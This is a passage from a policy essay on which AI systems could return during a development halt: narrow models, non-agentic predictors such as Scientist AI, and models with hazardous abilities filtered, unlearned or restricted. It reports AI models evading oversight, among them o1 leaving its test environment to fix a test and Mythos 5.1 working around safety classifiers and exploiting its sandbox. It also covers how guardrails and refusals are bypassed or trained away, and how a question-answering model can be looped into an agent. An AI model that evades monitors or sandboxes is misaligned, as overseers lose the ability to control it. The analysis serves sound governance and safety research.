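The entries below apply the Commission's and Aguirre's criteria to typical examples of three kinds of system. Neither has ruled on these exact cases.

| System | Draft by Scher and colleagues | European Commission's criteria | Aguirre's properties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protein-structure predictor | Drug-discovery research encouraged; large runs need approval or an exception | Narrow if it only models physical systems | Low autonomy, low generality |
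| Driving system | Named as a possible exception | Narrow if it only drives | High autonomy, low generality |
| Coding model | Not named as an exception | Code counts as text, so a large model is presumed general | Depends on its design, potentially high in all three |

The protein predictor looks like the easiest case. It estimates a protein's folded shape from the sequence of its building blocks, and it cannot write an email or operate a computer. The European Commission's closest example is a model trained specifically on "physical systems", which it treats as narrow even at 10²⁴ FLOP. Yet the *International AI Safety Report*, as noted earlier, classes some models of this kind as general-purpose. The disagreement is over how varied a model's uses within one field can be before it stops being narrow. A treaty would have to settle this explicitly, or each country would choose the reading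 that suited its laboratories.

A driving system operates autonomously and can kill people directly, but it is a good candidate for an exception because it does one job and a bad decision usually harms only people nearby. Existing authorities also know how to test vehicles. Classification becomes harder if the manufacturer starts from a general model that understands both images and language, perhaps so that the car can explain its decisions. The product would still be narrow, but inspectors would have to examine the general model inside it as well as what the car can do.

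Coding models are hard to classify as narrow or general. Coding appears to be a single domain, and a company could sell a coding model only as a tool for programmers. But the European Commission counts code as text, so a coding model trained with more than 10²³ FLOP meets its criterion for generality. The company could reply that the model does only a narrow set of tasks, an argument the Commission accepts for speech transcription. None of the Commission's examples covers code, so there is a case for either classification.

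The reply is not very convincing, because code is a means of doing other things. A model that can write and run programs can analyse data, control websites or search for weaknesses in a computer network. Writing useful software for a hospital or a bank also requires some knowledge of how it works. Restricting a model to code therefore limits its abilities much less than restricting it to proteins or roads.

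If officials wrongly classify a driving system as narrow, it may cause accidents, but it does not help anyone build a more capable general model. A strong coding model could, because AI research consists largely of writing code and running experiments. It might find algorithms that achieve the same results with less computation, which would make a compute threshold less effective because developers could train more capable models without crossing it. Scher and colleagues give this as a reason to stop before developers have trained AI that can automate much of AI development.

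In August 2025, Scher and colleagues did not think it was obvious that inference with existing models could do much to advance the creation of superintelligence. That judgement soon became dated, and by November 2026 METR was reporting on how Anthropic used AI to speed up its own research. Scher and colleagues also acknowledge that it is much harder to verify that nobody is using an old model for forbidden research than to verify that nobody is creating a new one. An inspector who sees a model debugging a program may not be able to tell whether the program manages invoices or trains neural networks.

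Governments could compromise by allowing only small coding models, or by permitting larger ones on monitored servers that block work on AI training. A model that suggests code but cannot run it would be somewhat safer, though a person could still run the code. The most defensible starting point is to leave new coding models off the list of narrow exceptions. Society would lose considerable benefits, because programming is among the most valuable uses of AI, but programmers would keep the coding models they already have.

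### Why narrow does not mean safe

Even a perfect test of generality would miss some dangerous systems. Biological design models learn patterns from DNA or protein sequences and propose new sequences. They can help researchers design medicines or enzymes, but similar methods might help someone make a virus more harmful or a toxin harder to detect. Such a model can have little generality or autonomy, and none of the tests described above would distinguish it from a harmless model in the same field.

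Scher and colleagues mention biological weapons as a possible case where attack is cheaper than defence. But their research restrictions cover only work that advances superintelligence or undermines verification, and a dangerous biological model might do neither. The technical body could suspend worrying runs, but not those below 10²² FLOP. Drug discovery, where much of the work on biological models happens, is on the draft's list of encouraged research.

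Some developers have responded by leaving hazardous data out of training. In 2025, researchers led by the Arc Institute, a nonprofit in California, released Evo 2, a model trained on DNA from across the tree of life. They excluded the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes humans, other animals and plants. A model trained without these genomes should be worse at designing such viruses.

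The exclusion has limits, partly because the researchers also released Evo 2's weights. Virus genomes are widely available, so a skilled user could train the model further on the missing data, probably with far less computation than the original training. The exclusion also makes the model less useful to scientists who develop vaccines or study outbreaks. Excluding data is worthwhile because it makes misuse harder, but it protects much better when the developer doesn't release the weights.

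Regulators have also tried a lower compute threshold for specialised models. President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI required companies to report on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The threshold was a thousand times lower, at 10²³, for models trained mainly on biological sequences. A lower threshold makes sense because a specialised model can reach a hazardous level of skill in its field with much less computation than a general one. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The order required reports but did not limit training, so it provides little evidence about how a lower cap would work during a halt.

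A lower threshold also has the weakness of any compute rule, since it would catch large, harmless models of crop genetics and miss a small model trained on carefully chosen virus data. Evo 2 took roughly 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, so the draft by Scher and colleagues would ban a similar model unless it received an exception. If officials granted one because the model was useful for medicine, their reason would not address its main danger.

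### Separate rules for each domain

Supporters of a narrow exception can reply that the purpose of a halt is to prevent general systems that nobody can control, not to deal with every danger from AI. Vehicle regulators can handle cars, medical regulators can handle diagnostic software, and biosecurity agencies can handle biological models. These regulators know their fields and dealt with dangerous products long before large neural networks existed.

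The EU already divides the work in a similar way. According to Mondaq's *EU AI Act News*, the AI Act's high-risk rules apply directly to AI in products such as toys and medical devices. For motor vehicles, civil aviation and rail, the Act mostly leaves AI requirements to be added through each sector's existing laws. A driving system can therefore fall outside the rules for general-purpose models and still face a demanding regulator.

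This reply is strong for driving and for most medical software, where a regulator can examine a product before anyone uses it. It is weaker for biology, where a design model may be a research tool or a downloadable file that no agency approves before release. Governments could add controls after the design stage, for example by requiring companies that sell custom DNA to screen their customers and the sequences they request. Such screening would also catch dangerous designs made without AI, but it would have to cover nearly every supplier, since a buyer with bad intentions would look for one that does not screen.

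Domain rules may also arrive late. Mondaq reports that the EU has postponed its rules for high-risk uses such as hiring and policing to December 2027, and those for AI safety components in regulated products to August 2028. If a halt ended for narrow systems before such rules took effect, developers could train and distribute models that nobody was yet responsible for checking. Governments could avoid this by allowing narrow systems one field at a time, as each regulator becomes ready. Driving systems and most diagnostic software could then return early, while biological design models would have to wait for controls on hazardous data, access to weights and DNA synthesis.

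## Could AI that answers but does not act be allowed first?

A government could let non-agentic general systems return first. They would answer questions, and people would decide what to do with the answers. Aguirre's scheme would allow general systems that lack autonomy. People use general models to understand a contract or check a proof, and narrow systems would not replace them. A rule that permits only non-agentic systems needs a workable definition of agency and some assurance that nobody can easily turn a permitted system into an agent.

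### What makes a system an agent

An agent observes its surroundings and acts on them to achieve goals. Its agency has five parts: goals, planning, memory that lasts from one step to the next, tools for affecting the world, and freedom to act without a person's approval. A system can have more or less of each, as these typical cases show:

| Part of agency | Route planner | Chatbot without tools | Coding agent |
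|---|---|---|---|
| Goals | Ranks routes by a fixed score | May have picked some up in training | Pursues the task a user sets, perhaps others too |
| Planning | Compares complete routes | Writes a plan if asked | Plans and revises as results come in |
| Memory | The current trip | The current conversation | Files and notes kept through a long task |
| Tools | None | None | Browser, files, programs |
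| Freedom to act | The driver makes every turn | The reader decides what to do | Takes many steps between approvals |

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) groups these parts differently, into three "pillars" of agency. "Affordances" are the actions open to a system, so they cover both tools and freedom to act. "Intelligence" includes knowledge and planning. "Goal-directedness" means preferring one outcome to another, and it requires some memory to keep track of the goal. A chess program is goal-directed because it prefers winning to losing. A classifier trained only to match its data has no such preference, but it gains one if its designers give one category twice the weight of another.

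Bengio and colleagues argue that an AI needs all three pillars to escape human control in the ways they fear, so removing any one would prevent most of that danger. But some are easier to remove than others. A company can disconnect a chatbot's tools in minutes, whereas any goals the model acquired in training remain in its weights.

### Earlier proposals: tool AI and AI services

In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Holden Karnofsky (2012), who then helped run the charity evaluator GiveWell, criticised the organisation now called MIRI for neglecting the difference between a "tool" and an "agent". A tool, such as Google Maps, calculates which action would best serve some purpose and displays the result, while an agent also carries out the action. Karnofsky thought programmers could separate these two steps in almost any software, and he expected very advanced AI to work as a tool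 by default.

Eric Drexler, an engineer known for early work on nanotechnology, proposed a different approach, "comprehensive AI services", in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). Many specialised systems would together provide general ability, each with a bounded task such as translating a text or designing a circuit. Some services would develop new ones, so the collection could keep improving without any single system pursuing long-term goals. The services may act, so the proposal depends on limiting the scope and duration of each task. Drexler did not dismiss the danger from agents. *Unfortunately, I think that tool AIs want to become agents*, an online forum post, quotes him as saying that the importance of such concerns is "assumed, not debated".

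### How Scientist AI would work

Karnofsky's tool would leave out the final step of acting. Bengio and colleagues want to go further and train a system that has no goals. They call it "Scientist AI", and it has two main components.

The first, a "world model", produces theories that could explain a set of observations. It keeps several theories and gives each a probability, which is higher for theories that are shorter and fit the data better. Each additional bit in a theory's description halves its initial probability.

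The second component, an "inference machine", takes a question and a possible answer and estimates the probability that the answer is true. Suppose somebody asks whether a new drug will damage the liver. One theory, with a probability of 70%, implies a 10% chance of damage. A rival theory, with a probability of 30%, implies a 60% chance. The inference machine should weight each prediction by the probability of its theory:

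0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.25

The answer is therefore 25%. In practice there would be far too many theories to add up, so a neural network would approximate the result.

A chatbot first learns to continue text as a person might. Scientist AI would instead record, for example, that somebody wrote "this drug is safe" and then estimate whether the drug is safe, considering the author's motives and other possible causes of the statement. It would answer each question with no memory of earlier ones.

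Finally, Scientist AI could serve as a guardrail for other AI systems. If an AI agent proposed deleting a database, Scientist AI would consider the plausible readings of its safety rules and estimate the probability that the deletion violates at least one of them. If that probability exceeded a set threshold, the guardrail would block the deletion.

### What LawZero had built by late 2026

Bengio founded LawZero, a nonprofit in Montreal, in June 2025 to build Scientist AI. LawZero's main result so far is theoretical, a formal safety argument for the part of the system that makes predictions (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*). The argument relies on "consequence-invariant" training, in which the predictor learns from a fixed dataset and never receives a reward for what happens after someone uses its answers. The predictor may predict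 that an announcement will cause a bank run, but training does not reward it for causing or preventing one.

The central theorem limits the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor:

probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R

R is the largest share of dangerous predictors, before training, among those that score about equally well on the training objective. C is the largest factor by which training could multiply this share. If R were one in a million and C were 100, the probability would be at most one in 10,000. Bengio and colleagues expect R to be tiny because serious harm would take many coordinated underestimates of danger. They expect C to be small because training contains no direct signal that favours harmful predictors. The theorem proves the inequality, but a real system's safety depends on whether both expectations are correct.

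The argument also does not cover misuse, mistakes caused by too little data or computation, or agents that somebody builds on top of the predictor. It assumes a process that reliably separates facts from people's claims. The paper lists requirements for this process but provides no finished algorithm.

The experiments on LawZero's research page in November 2026 used other developers' models and did not test whether Scientist AI works. Its researchers disturbed the internal activity of Llama, Olmo and Qwen models with 8 to 32 billion parameters while each model processed a particular sentence. The models could identify which sentence had been affected, often with perfect accuracy. With examples in the prompt, they could also learn to distinguish two kinds of disturbance, one associated with training and the other sometimes used when running a model. A model might therefore be able to recognise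 when it is being trained, which would make its behaviour in training less informative.

In July 2026, LawZero (2026) announced that the chip maker Nvidia had donated computing resources to train and evaluate core components at scale. According to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, published in November, LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, starting with the guardrail.

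A government could hardly base an early exemption on a system that no one has yet demonstrated. The exemption might also have to cover a very large training run. In TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans*, Bengio says a guardrail must be at least as smart as the agent it monitors, and that LawZero would need resources to train it at the scale of current frontier models. Training at that scale would exceed the 10²⁴ FLOP limit in the draft by Scher and colleagues. CBS News' *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says* reports that Bengio now wants companies and governments to stop developing ever more capable AI, but such a halt would probably need an exception for a full-scale version of his project.

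### Would agents outperform the permitted tools?

The best-known case against tool AI is economic. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, Gwern Branwen argues that users want results, and advice is only a substitute for them. Human review also slows decisions. If it takes half the time needed for a decision, even infinitely fast software can only double the speed. Review can also make results worse. In "advanced chess", where people play with computer assistance, human judgement at first improved the results. By around 2007, as the programs improved, human mistakes, including misclicks, increasingly decided games.

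Gwern's second argument is that an agent can learn more from the same resources because it chooses which data to study, how long to think and which experiment to run. An agent can also behave as a tool by only answering, so in principle the best agent should be at least as good as the best tool.

This second argument covers different kinds of action. Many of Gwern's examples take place inside the computer, such as concentrating on part of an image or choosing which data to train on. A developer could allow these without letting the system send an email. Experiments take place in the outside world, but Bengio and colleagues propose that a non-agentic system estimate how much each experiment would reduce uncertainty, and that people carry out the most informative ones. That would preserve much of the scientific benefit, although people would still determine how fast the work goes.

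Even so, permitted tools would probably trail agents on many tasks. The *International AI Safety Report* finds that recent progress has come increasingly from post-training, which often rewards success at tasks, and this fits Gwern's view. A halt changes the competition, because a company cannot legally switch to an agent when its rival's tool is better. Gwern accepts that regulation may slow or stop the adoption of agents, but expects the pressure to adopt them to remain. During a halt, companies would push against the rule, and they might start by weakening human approval. An employee who approves hundreds of suggestions an hour no longer has much control, even though the software has not changed.

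### How easily could somebody turn a predictor into an agent?

A loop may be enough to turn a model that only answers questions into an agent. A user chooses a goal, asks the model what an agent would do next to achieve it, has a program carry out the answer, and includes the result in the next question. The program supplies the memory and the tools. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that somebody could turn Scientist AI into an agent in this way, intentionally or inadvertently.

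The model may even recommend that it be allowed to act. *Tools want to become agents*, another forum post, describes asking a tool for the best plan to achieve a goal with the resources its owner controls. Those resources include the AI itself, so the best plan may be to let it act. The tool could give this answer without any wish for freedom, just by accurately estimating what works.

Bengio and colleagues reply that a second copy of Scientist AI could check each question and answer and block those that are too risky. They add that technical measures must be backed by laws and treaties. Their reply is fairly convincing when a company keeps the model on its own servers. It fails for open weights, because anyone who downloads the model can run it without that check. Rules that permit non-agentic systems should therefore not permit releasing their weights.

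Better predictors could also add to the overhang. *llms as a planning overhang* argues that language models that only answer questions are largely harmless, but could give later agents a head start in planning. It suggests that it might be better to speed up research on agents and slow down work on planning tools, so that agents arrive while there is less for them to exploit. That would defeat the purpose of a halt. Governments could instead cap the capability of the tools they permit, though this would make them less useful.

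### Can goals arise without anyone adding them?

A model might develop goals during training even if nobody gives it tools. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, from If Anyone Builds It, argues that AIs tend to become more driven as developers train them to be more effective. Its examples include OpenAI's o1 model, which got out of its test environment to fix a broken test. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) says today's training could have this effect because models first imitate text by people, who have goals, and then receive rewards for answers that users approve of.

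Scientist AI is meant to avoid both causes through its treatment of human writing and its consequence-invariant training. A theory with a hidden agenda would also take more bits to describe, which lowers its probability. But a forecast can still make itself true, for example by discouraging a candidate's supporters from voting. If several forecasts would each come true once published, choosing among them influences the world. To avoid this, Bengio and colleagues proposed in 2025 asking the AI what would happen if nobody ever saw the forecast.

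The hardest case is a hidden goal-seeking process that forms inside the network and distorts its answers about safety while giving sensible explanations. Bengio and colleagues argue that such distortions are very unlikely because they would have to be coordinated, but they accept that some of the network's internal beliefs may never appear in its explanations. Their argument gives considerably stronger grounds for expecting safety than simply taking away a model's tools, but the design has not yet been tested by training such a system at scale and trying hard to make it fail.

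It also offers little reassurance about existing chatbots, because developers trained most of them in the ways Scientist AI is supposed to avoid. Without tools, an existing chatbot is non-agentic only in that it cannot act directly. Letting people question such models is a modest step, since developers have already trained them and know something about their behaviour, but letting developers train much stronger models under the label "non-agentic" would be far riskier.

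### One model, two added permissions

Suppose a government permits a company to run a question-answering model on its own servers, at first without tools, and inspectors can read the server logs. A customer could still write a program at home that acts on the model's answers and sends back the results, but the logs would show only questions and answers. Thousands of rapid questions, each reporting the result of the last answer, would look suspicious. But a student debugging a program with the model's help might send a similar series more slowly, so inspectors could not be sure which customers were letting the model act.

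The company then adds a browser so that the model can cite recent news, which means its servers have to contact outside websites. If the permit forbids outside connections, inspectors should be able to find the violation in network records. This is the first step at which they could detect a violation reliably. If the permit allows browsing "for reading only", violations are harder to detect, because a request for a web page can also send information out or submit a form. A store of saved pages, like the one OpenAI now uses in training, would avoid most of this problem.

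Next, the company lets the model run code, perhaps to make its arithmetic more reliable. Code can also save notes, contact websites and send the model new questions, so this one permission could give the model memory, tools and a loop. Inspectors could require an isolated environment that deletes everything after each answer, but they would then have to check that the isolation holds. OpenAI's own isolation failed in July 2026. Checking what each program does would take much more work than checking whether a connection exists.

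The weights are identical at all three steps, so an inspector who examined only the model would find no change. The permit therefore has to specify the connections, storage and programs around the model. If the permit required only a "non-agentic" system, the company could argue at every step that the model was still just answering a person's question.

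## Could general models return with their hazardous capabilities removed or restricted?

The permits described so far limit how a model can act. A government could instead let general models return with their tools, as long as they cannot help anyone cause mass harm. This is the capability rule Finke sketches, and developers could meet it by removing hazardous capabilities or restricting them. Removal means the model lacks the ability, either because it never learned the relevant knowledge or because its developer erased it. Under restriction, the model has the ability, but it refuses dangerous requests, a filter blocks them, or the company offers the full version only to vetted customers.

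The difference between removing and restricting a capability matters most when the weights leave the developer's control. Someone who steals a restricted model gets its dangerous abilities too, but would still have to teach virology to a model that never learned it. However, the best evidence for removal comes from fairly small experimental models, while developers already restrict commercial frontier models.

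### Filtering the training data

The simplest way to keep hazardous knowledge out of a model is to delete the hazardous text before training. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance* on dual-use biology, which can serve both medicine and weapons. Most of them work at EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, or at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI systems. Their software searched every document for terms such as "pathogen". The stricter of two filters discarded any document with at least two such terms, about 8% of the documents in the main phase of training. In the final phase, the milder filter used a small language model to identify and keep flagged documents that were harmless. Filtering took less than 1% of the computation used for training.

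The researchers then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). They tested them on WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test of knowledge that is related to biological weapons but harmless in itself. A model could score 46% without that knowledge by always choosing the longest of the four answers. The researchers therefore dropped questions that other models could guess, and in a second version of the test they had the model rate each answer without seeing the alternatives. The models trained on filtered data did no better than chance on this second version. The researchers saw no loss in unrelated subjects or in common-sense reasoning.

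O'Brien and colleagues also tried to put the knowledge back by fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a smaller dataset. The filtered models resisted 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of the missing biology, more than ten times what earlier safeguards had withstood. But the attack took only about 17 hours on two chips, and the researchers accept that anyone able to start it could run it for longer. They expect good data to be harder to obtain than computing time. The WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000 to make, and those cover only the harmless substitute for weapons knowledge.

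In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi (Anthropic) and Radford (an independent researcher) (2026) hid individual tokens instead of whole documents, so a model could still learn from a history article that mentions a drug. Their models had at most 1.8 billion parameters, too few to show dangerous abilities, so they tried to remove medical knowledge while keeping biology. Their largest model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computation. When they deleted whole documents instead, the equivalent figure was about 1/30. The token-filtered model scored around chance on two sets of medical exam questions, with no noticeable loss in other subjects.

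Filtering had a larger effect on larger models, measured against unfiltered models of the same size, which is encouraging for much larger models. But the filtered models still got better at medicine as they grew, only more slowly, so a filter that keeps a small model harmless may not be enough for a frontier model. Rathi and Radford also found that their filtered models learned to refuse medical questions better than the unfiltered one did, which is evidence against the common worry that a model has to understand a dangerous topic to refuse questions about it.

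In October 2026, it was still unclear whether filtering lasts equally well in biological design models such as Evo 2. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) took up the question that month. Commercial practice is harder to judge. O'Brien and colleagues found that several frontier developers mentioned filtering harmful text, but that none explained precisely what they had removed or how they had checked the result. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), published in November, describes filters for explicit content and personal data but leaves filters for individual harms for later.

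### Unlearning after training

Developers can't use filtering on a model that already exists, but they can use unlearning, which changes the model's weights so that it no longer produces the hazardous knowledge. In "circuit breaking", one of the strongest methods, the developer trains the model so that its internal activity is scrambled on dangerous topics and unchanged on harmless ones.

O'Brien and colleagues applied circuit breaking to their unfiltered 6.9-billion-parameter model. At first it worked about as well as filtering. It did slightly better on the ordinary multiple-choice questions and slightly worse on the version that didn't show the answer choices, and its effect on general ability was similarly small. They then fine-tuned the filtered models and the circuit-broken model on Wikipedia text unrelated to biology. The filtered models still lacked the hazardous knowledge, but the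 circuit-broken model soon regained it. A company that adapted a circuit-broken model to its own documents could therefore undo the safeguard unintentionally.

The likely reason is that unlearning mostly hides knowledge. A survey, *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), reports that fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples restored most of the hazardous capabilities that a standard method, RMU, had suppressed. *Faithful Dual-constrained Erasure for Robust LLM Safety Alignment* (2026) similarly finds that models learn to suppress the knowledge and do not lose it. It proposes a method that limits this and reports significantly better results than earlier methods. Some caution is sensible until other researchers have tried to break it, because TAR, an earlier method built to resist tampering, did poorly in outside tests.

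### Confining knowledge to parts that can be deleted

A developer could also let the model learn the hazardous material but force that knowledge into a small part of the network, and delete this part after training. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, tested a version of this idea at Anthropic and its fellowship programme. The method has four steps:

1. The developer reserves a few components in every layer. In the main experiment these were one of 32 attention heads, which relate words to each other, and 64 of 4,096 other units.
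2. When the model reads text labelled as hazardous, only the reserved weights change.
3. When it reads text confidently labelled as safe, the reserved part is off, so the rest of the network learns to work without it. Text with an uncertain label can change all the weights.
4. After training, the developer sets the reserved weights to zero.

Localisation's main advantage over filtering is that it tolerates labelling errors, which are common. Shilov and colleagues note that when the classifier in *Deep Ignorance* catches 98% of hazardous biology, fewer than half of the documents it flags are hazardous. A filter has to either discard the harmless ones too or let some hazardous ones through. With localisation, unlabelled hazardous text still tends to change the reserved part of the network, where the model already keeps related knowledge. In a small test with two languages, up to 40% of the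 text in the unwanted language was unlabelled. The rest of the network learned no more from this unlabelled text than an ordinary model would learn from a fiftieth of it.

In the main experiment, the researchers removed biology from a model with 254 million parameters trained on the English Wikipedia. The resulting model was worse at biology than filtered models with the same general ability, but reaching a given level of general ability took about 5% to 6% more computation. To relearn biology to the level of an unfiltered model, the model needed 92 million tokens of biology text, the same as a strictly filtered model, whereas a model treated with RMU needed 13 million. That is about two-thirds of the 137 million or so tokens of biology in the entire training set, which suggests that most of the knowledge was gone.

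Shilov and colleagues describe the result as a proof of concept. Their model was orders of magnitude smaller than frontier models, and they measured how well it predicted text, not whether it could help with a dangerous task. They also point out that one training run yields two models, a full version for trusted researchers and a reduced one for everyone else. Companies may like having both, but this complicates a halt because the hazardous version exists until someone deletes it. Inspectors would have to confirm that the company had destroyed or secured it.

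### What removal would require during a halt

Filtering and this kind of localisation both require training a model from scratch, which a training limit restricts. Each model in *Deep Ignorance* took about 2.3 × 10²² FLOP, by the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token. That falls within the monitored band in the draft by Scher and colleagues, but a filtered model of frontier size would exceed the draft's upper limit. Governments could bring back existing models with restrictions or unlearning, but they would have to permit a very large new training run to get a frontier model that never learned the hazardous material.

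*Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (October 2026) proposes avoiding this problem by moving hazardous knowledge within an already trained model. The method applies to models built from many "experts", sub-networks of which only some are active for any given input. It would gather the hazardous knowledge in certain experts, which the developer could then remove. If this works at scale, it would suit a halt much better than filtering, because developers could use it on models they have already built.

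### Why virology is easier to remove than hacking

O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering training data works for precise knowledge that comes from a small share of the documents, and fails for general tendencies. Other researchers had found that models trained on data filtered for toxic text were sometimes easier to manipulate. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* similarly finds that filtering limits harmful capabilities better when developers apply it to broad domains of knowledge than to narrower behaviours.

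Parts of virology fit this description well. The details of how a laboratory altered a particular virus appear in a limited number of papers, and a model can draft contracts or debug software without having read them. But when Shilov and colleagues filtered out only the biology articles, the model also got worse at predicting text about the neighbouring subjects of medicine, chemistry and the environment.

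Hacking draws mostly on general skills. A developer could delete every tutorial on breaking into computers from the training data, but a model that is good at programming could still read code and notice mistakes, which is also how programmers repair software. OpenAI's "Critical" level of cyber capability includes finding previously unknown security flaws, and filtering can't remove descriptions of these flaws because none have been written yet.

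Persuasion and AI research present the same difficulty. Persuasion depends on fluent language and an understanding of people, which a general model needs for nearly everything it does. Deleting papers on machine learning would probably slow a model down at AI research, but that work is mostly programming and experiments, and a strong programmer who knows statistics could recover much of the field. None of the removal experiments described here tried to remove any of these three skills, so the case against removing them is untested and rests on reasoning about what the skills consist of.

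### Giving the model the missing knowledge

Even after successful removal, a user can put the missing text into the prompt or let the model search for it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions that a non-expert could answer easily given the right scientific abstract. When the abstract was in the prompt, the filtered models did well, much like the unfiltered one. Circuit breaking made the models worse at using the abstract, so it complements filtering. No combination of methods withstood attacks that used both fine-tuning and supplied text.

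O'Brien and colleagues note that a person who can find the text by searching may not gain much from the model. That is reasonable for the weak models they tested, but less reassuring for a frontier model, which could explain a difficult paper, combine it with others and help when an experiment failed. The same gap can be useful when a company keeps the weights on its own servers, because the company could connect a database of sensitive biology for vetted researchers only and give everyone else a model that lacks the knowledge. This would again depend on controlling access.

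### Fable and Mythos, one model with two sets of safeguards

Anthropic already sells one model in two versions. In June 2026 it released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 followed on 1 September. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the 5.1 models states that they have the same weights and differ only in their safeguards.

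Fable 5.1 screens cyber requests in two stages. A simple detector called a probe monitors the model's internal activity in every conversation and flags anything related to cybersecurity. A separate language model then reviews the flagged conversations, and the system uses both results to determine whether to block them. On most interfaces, the older, weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answers blocked requests instead. Because these safeguards triggered throughout Anthropic's tests of cyber capability, the company concludes that Fable 5.1 performs almost the same as Opus 4.8 on such tasks. In effect, the safeguards reduce its cyber capability to that of an earlier model while leaving its other capabilities at the frontier.

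The hazardous abilities remain in the model's weights. In a test based on known flaws in Firefox, with some of the browser's defences absent, Mythos 5.1 built a working attack in 245 of 250 attempts, compared with 131 for Claude Opus 5. In biology, Anthropic judges that the model could meaningfully help somebody with basic technical training to make a known weapon. It thinks, "with some uncertainty", that the model cannot replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one.

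Attack and defence require similar skills, so Anthropic has to separate them by circumstances. It lets Fable 5.1 look for weaknesses in source code, which programmers write, but not in compiled programs, which customers receive. Defenders usually have the source code, while attackers often do not. Anthropic acknowledges that the filters still block some harmless work and trigger more often than those on Opus 5.

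### How OpenAI restricts Astra

OpenAI slowed the development of GPT-6 Astra in August because of its possible cyber capabilities, then released the model in restricted form on 3 September. This is a real case of partial resumption by capability. Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* reports that the public version reviews code for security problems and repairs them, but refuses requests such as writing a demonstration attack. Only a small group of testers got the most advanced cyber features, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). OpenAI then planned to offer these features to members of Daybreak Blue, one tier of its programme for cyber defenders.

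Before Astra's release, OpenAI had already divided access to an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, into tiers. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) gives the share of advanced cyber requests that each version answered in OpenAI's own test:

| Version | What changes | Requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| Sol with standard safeguards | Nothing | 1.5% |
| Sol through Daybreak Blue | No outer filters | 2% |
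| GPT-5.6-Cyber through Daybreak Red | Further training to refuse less | 95% |

Removing the outer filters made hardly any difference on these requests, so the model's trained refusals were evidently blocking most of them. Further training then turned nearly all of those refusals into answers. OpenAI says this training also improved performance on some tasks, so it did more than remove refusals. Even so, the results show that a developer that controls the weights can reverse a restriction almost completely. A thief with the weights and some skill could try to do the same.

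Both companies have also loosened some limits within months. Fable 5.1 blocks less defensive work than Fable 5 did. GPT-5.5-Cyber, the predecessor of GPT-5.6-Cyber, answered only 57.3% of the advanced requests, according to The Next Web. These changes may be well justified, since defenders need capable tools. But a government that permitted restricted models would have to decide whether a company may change these limits on its own.

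Vetting creates a further problem because somebody has to choose who gets the full model. When Mythos 5.1 came out, only certain US organisations could use it (eWeek, *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, 2026). Such a restriction may be acceptable in a company's own halt, but other parties to an international halt would probably object.

### How well do the restrictions hold?

Anthropic had outside firms attack Fable 5.1's cyber safeguards and published the results in the model's system card. Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours and more than 6,500 requests on tasks that required reproducing a known attack. It found no universal bypass and got no complete attack from Fable 5.1 alone. In four sessions, it got a working attack by also using a second, less capable model. Anthropic expects that weaker models could produce comparable results by themselves. 10a Labs sent more than 6,700 prompts and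 got nothing it could turn into a weapon. Gray Swan's automated attacker got useful information from two of 200 questions.

These are good results, but Anthropic hired the first two firms and reported all the findings itself. A few days of testing also cannot show what a determined group would achieve in a year. Anthropic describes bypassing the safeguards as "extremely difficult, though not impossible".

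Government testers have had more success against an earlier OpenAI model. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that AISI's experts found a bypass that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI gave them, including in long tasks where the model acts as an agent. Astra is two generations newer, and OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says, based on internal and external tests, that it is significantly harder to bypass than Sol. OpenAI can also make Astra refuse a wider range of requests from users it flags as high-risk. The AISI result still shows that a restriction can seem secure to its developer and fail against skilled outsiders, so a permit should depend on repeated testing by people the company did not choose.

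### Which halts could this end?

Restricting hazardous capabilities suits a halt prompted by misuse, because the danger then depends on a person asking the model for help, and the company can put filters, refusals and identity checks between the two. Imperfect safeguards can still be useful. If they turn away most attackers and make the rest spend months looking for a bypass, the public can have the model's other benefits at a much lower risk.

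If a halt was prompted by fear of losing control of AI, limiting customers' access may not be enough, because the danger can begin with the model itself. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July came from OpenAI's own test. Developers also keep and use the unrestricted versions of their models. Anthropic's internal monitoring caught rare cases of Mythos 5.1 working around safety classifiers or faulty permission checks, apparently to finish a user's task. During outside testing, the model also exploited a weakness in its sandbox to read files it should not have been able to reach. Anthropic rates that incident as low in severity.

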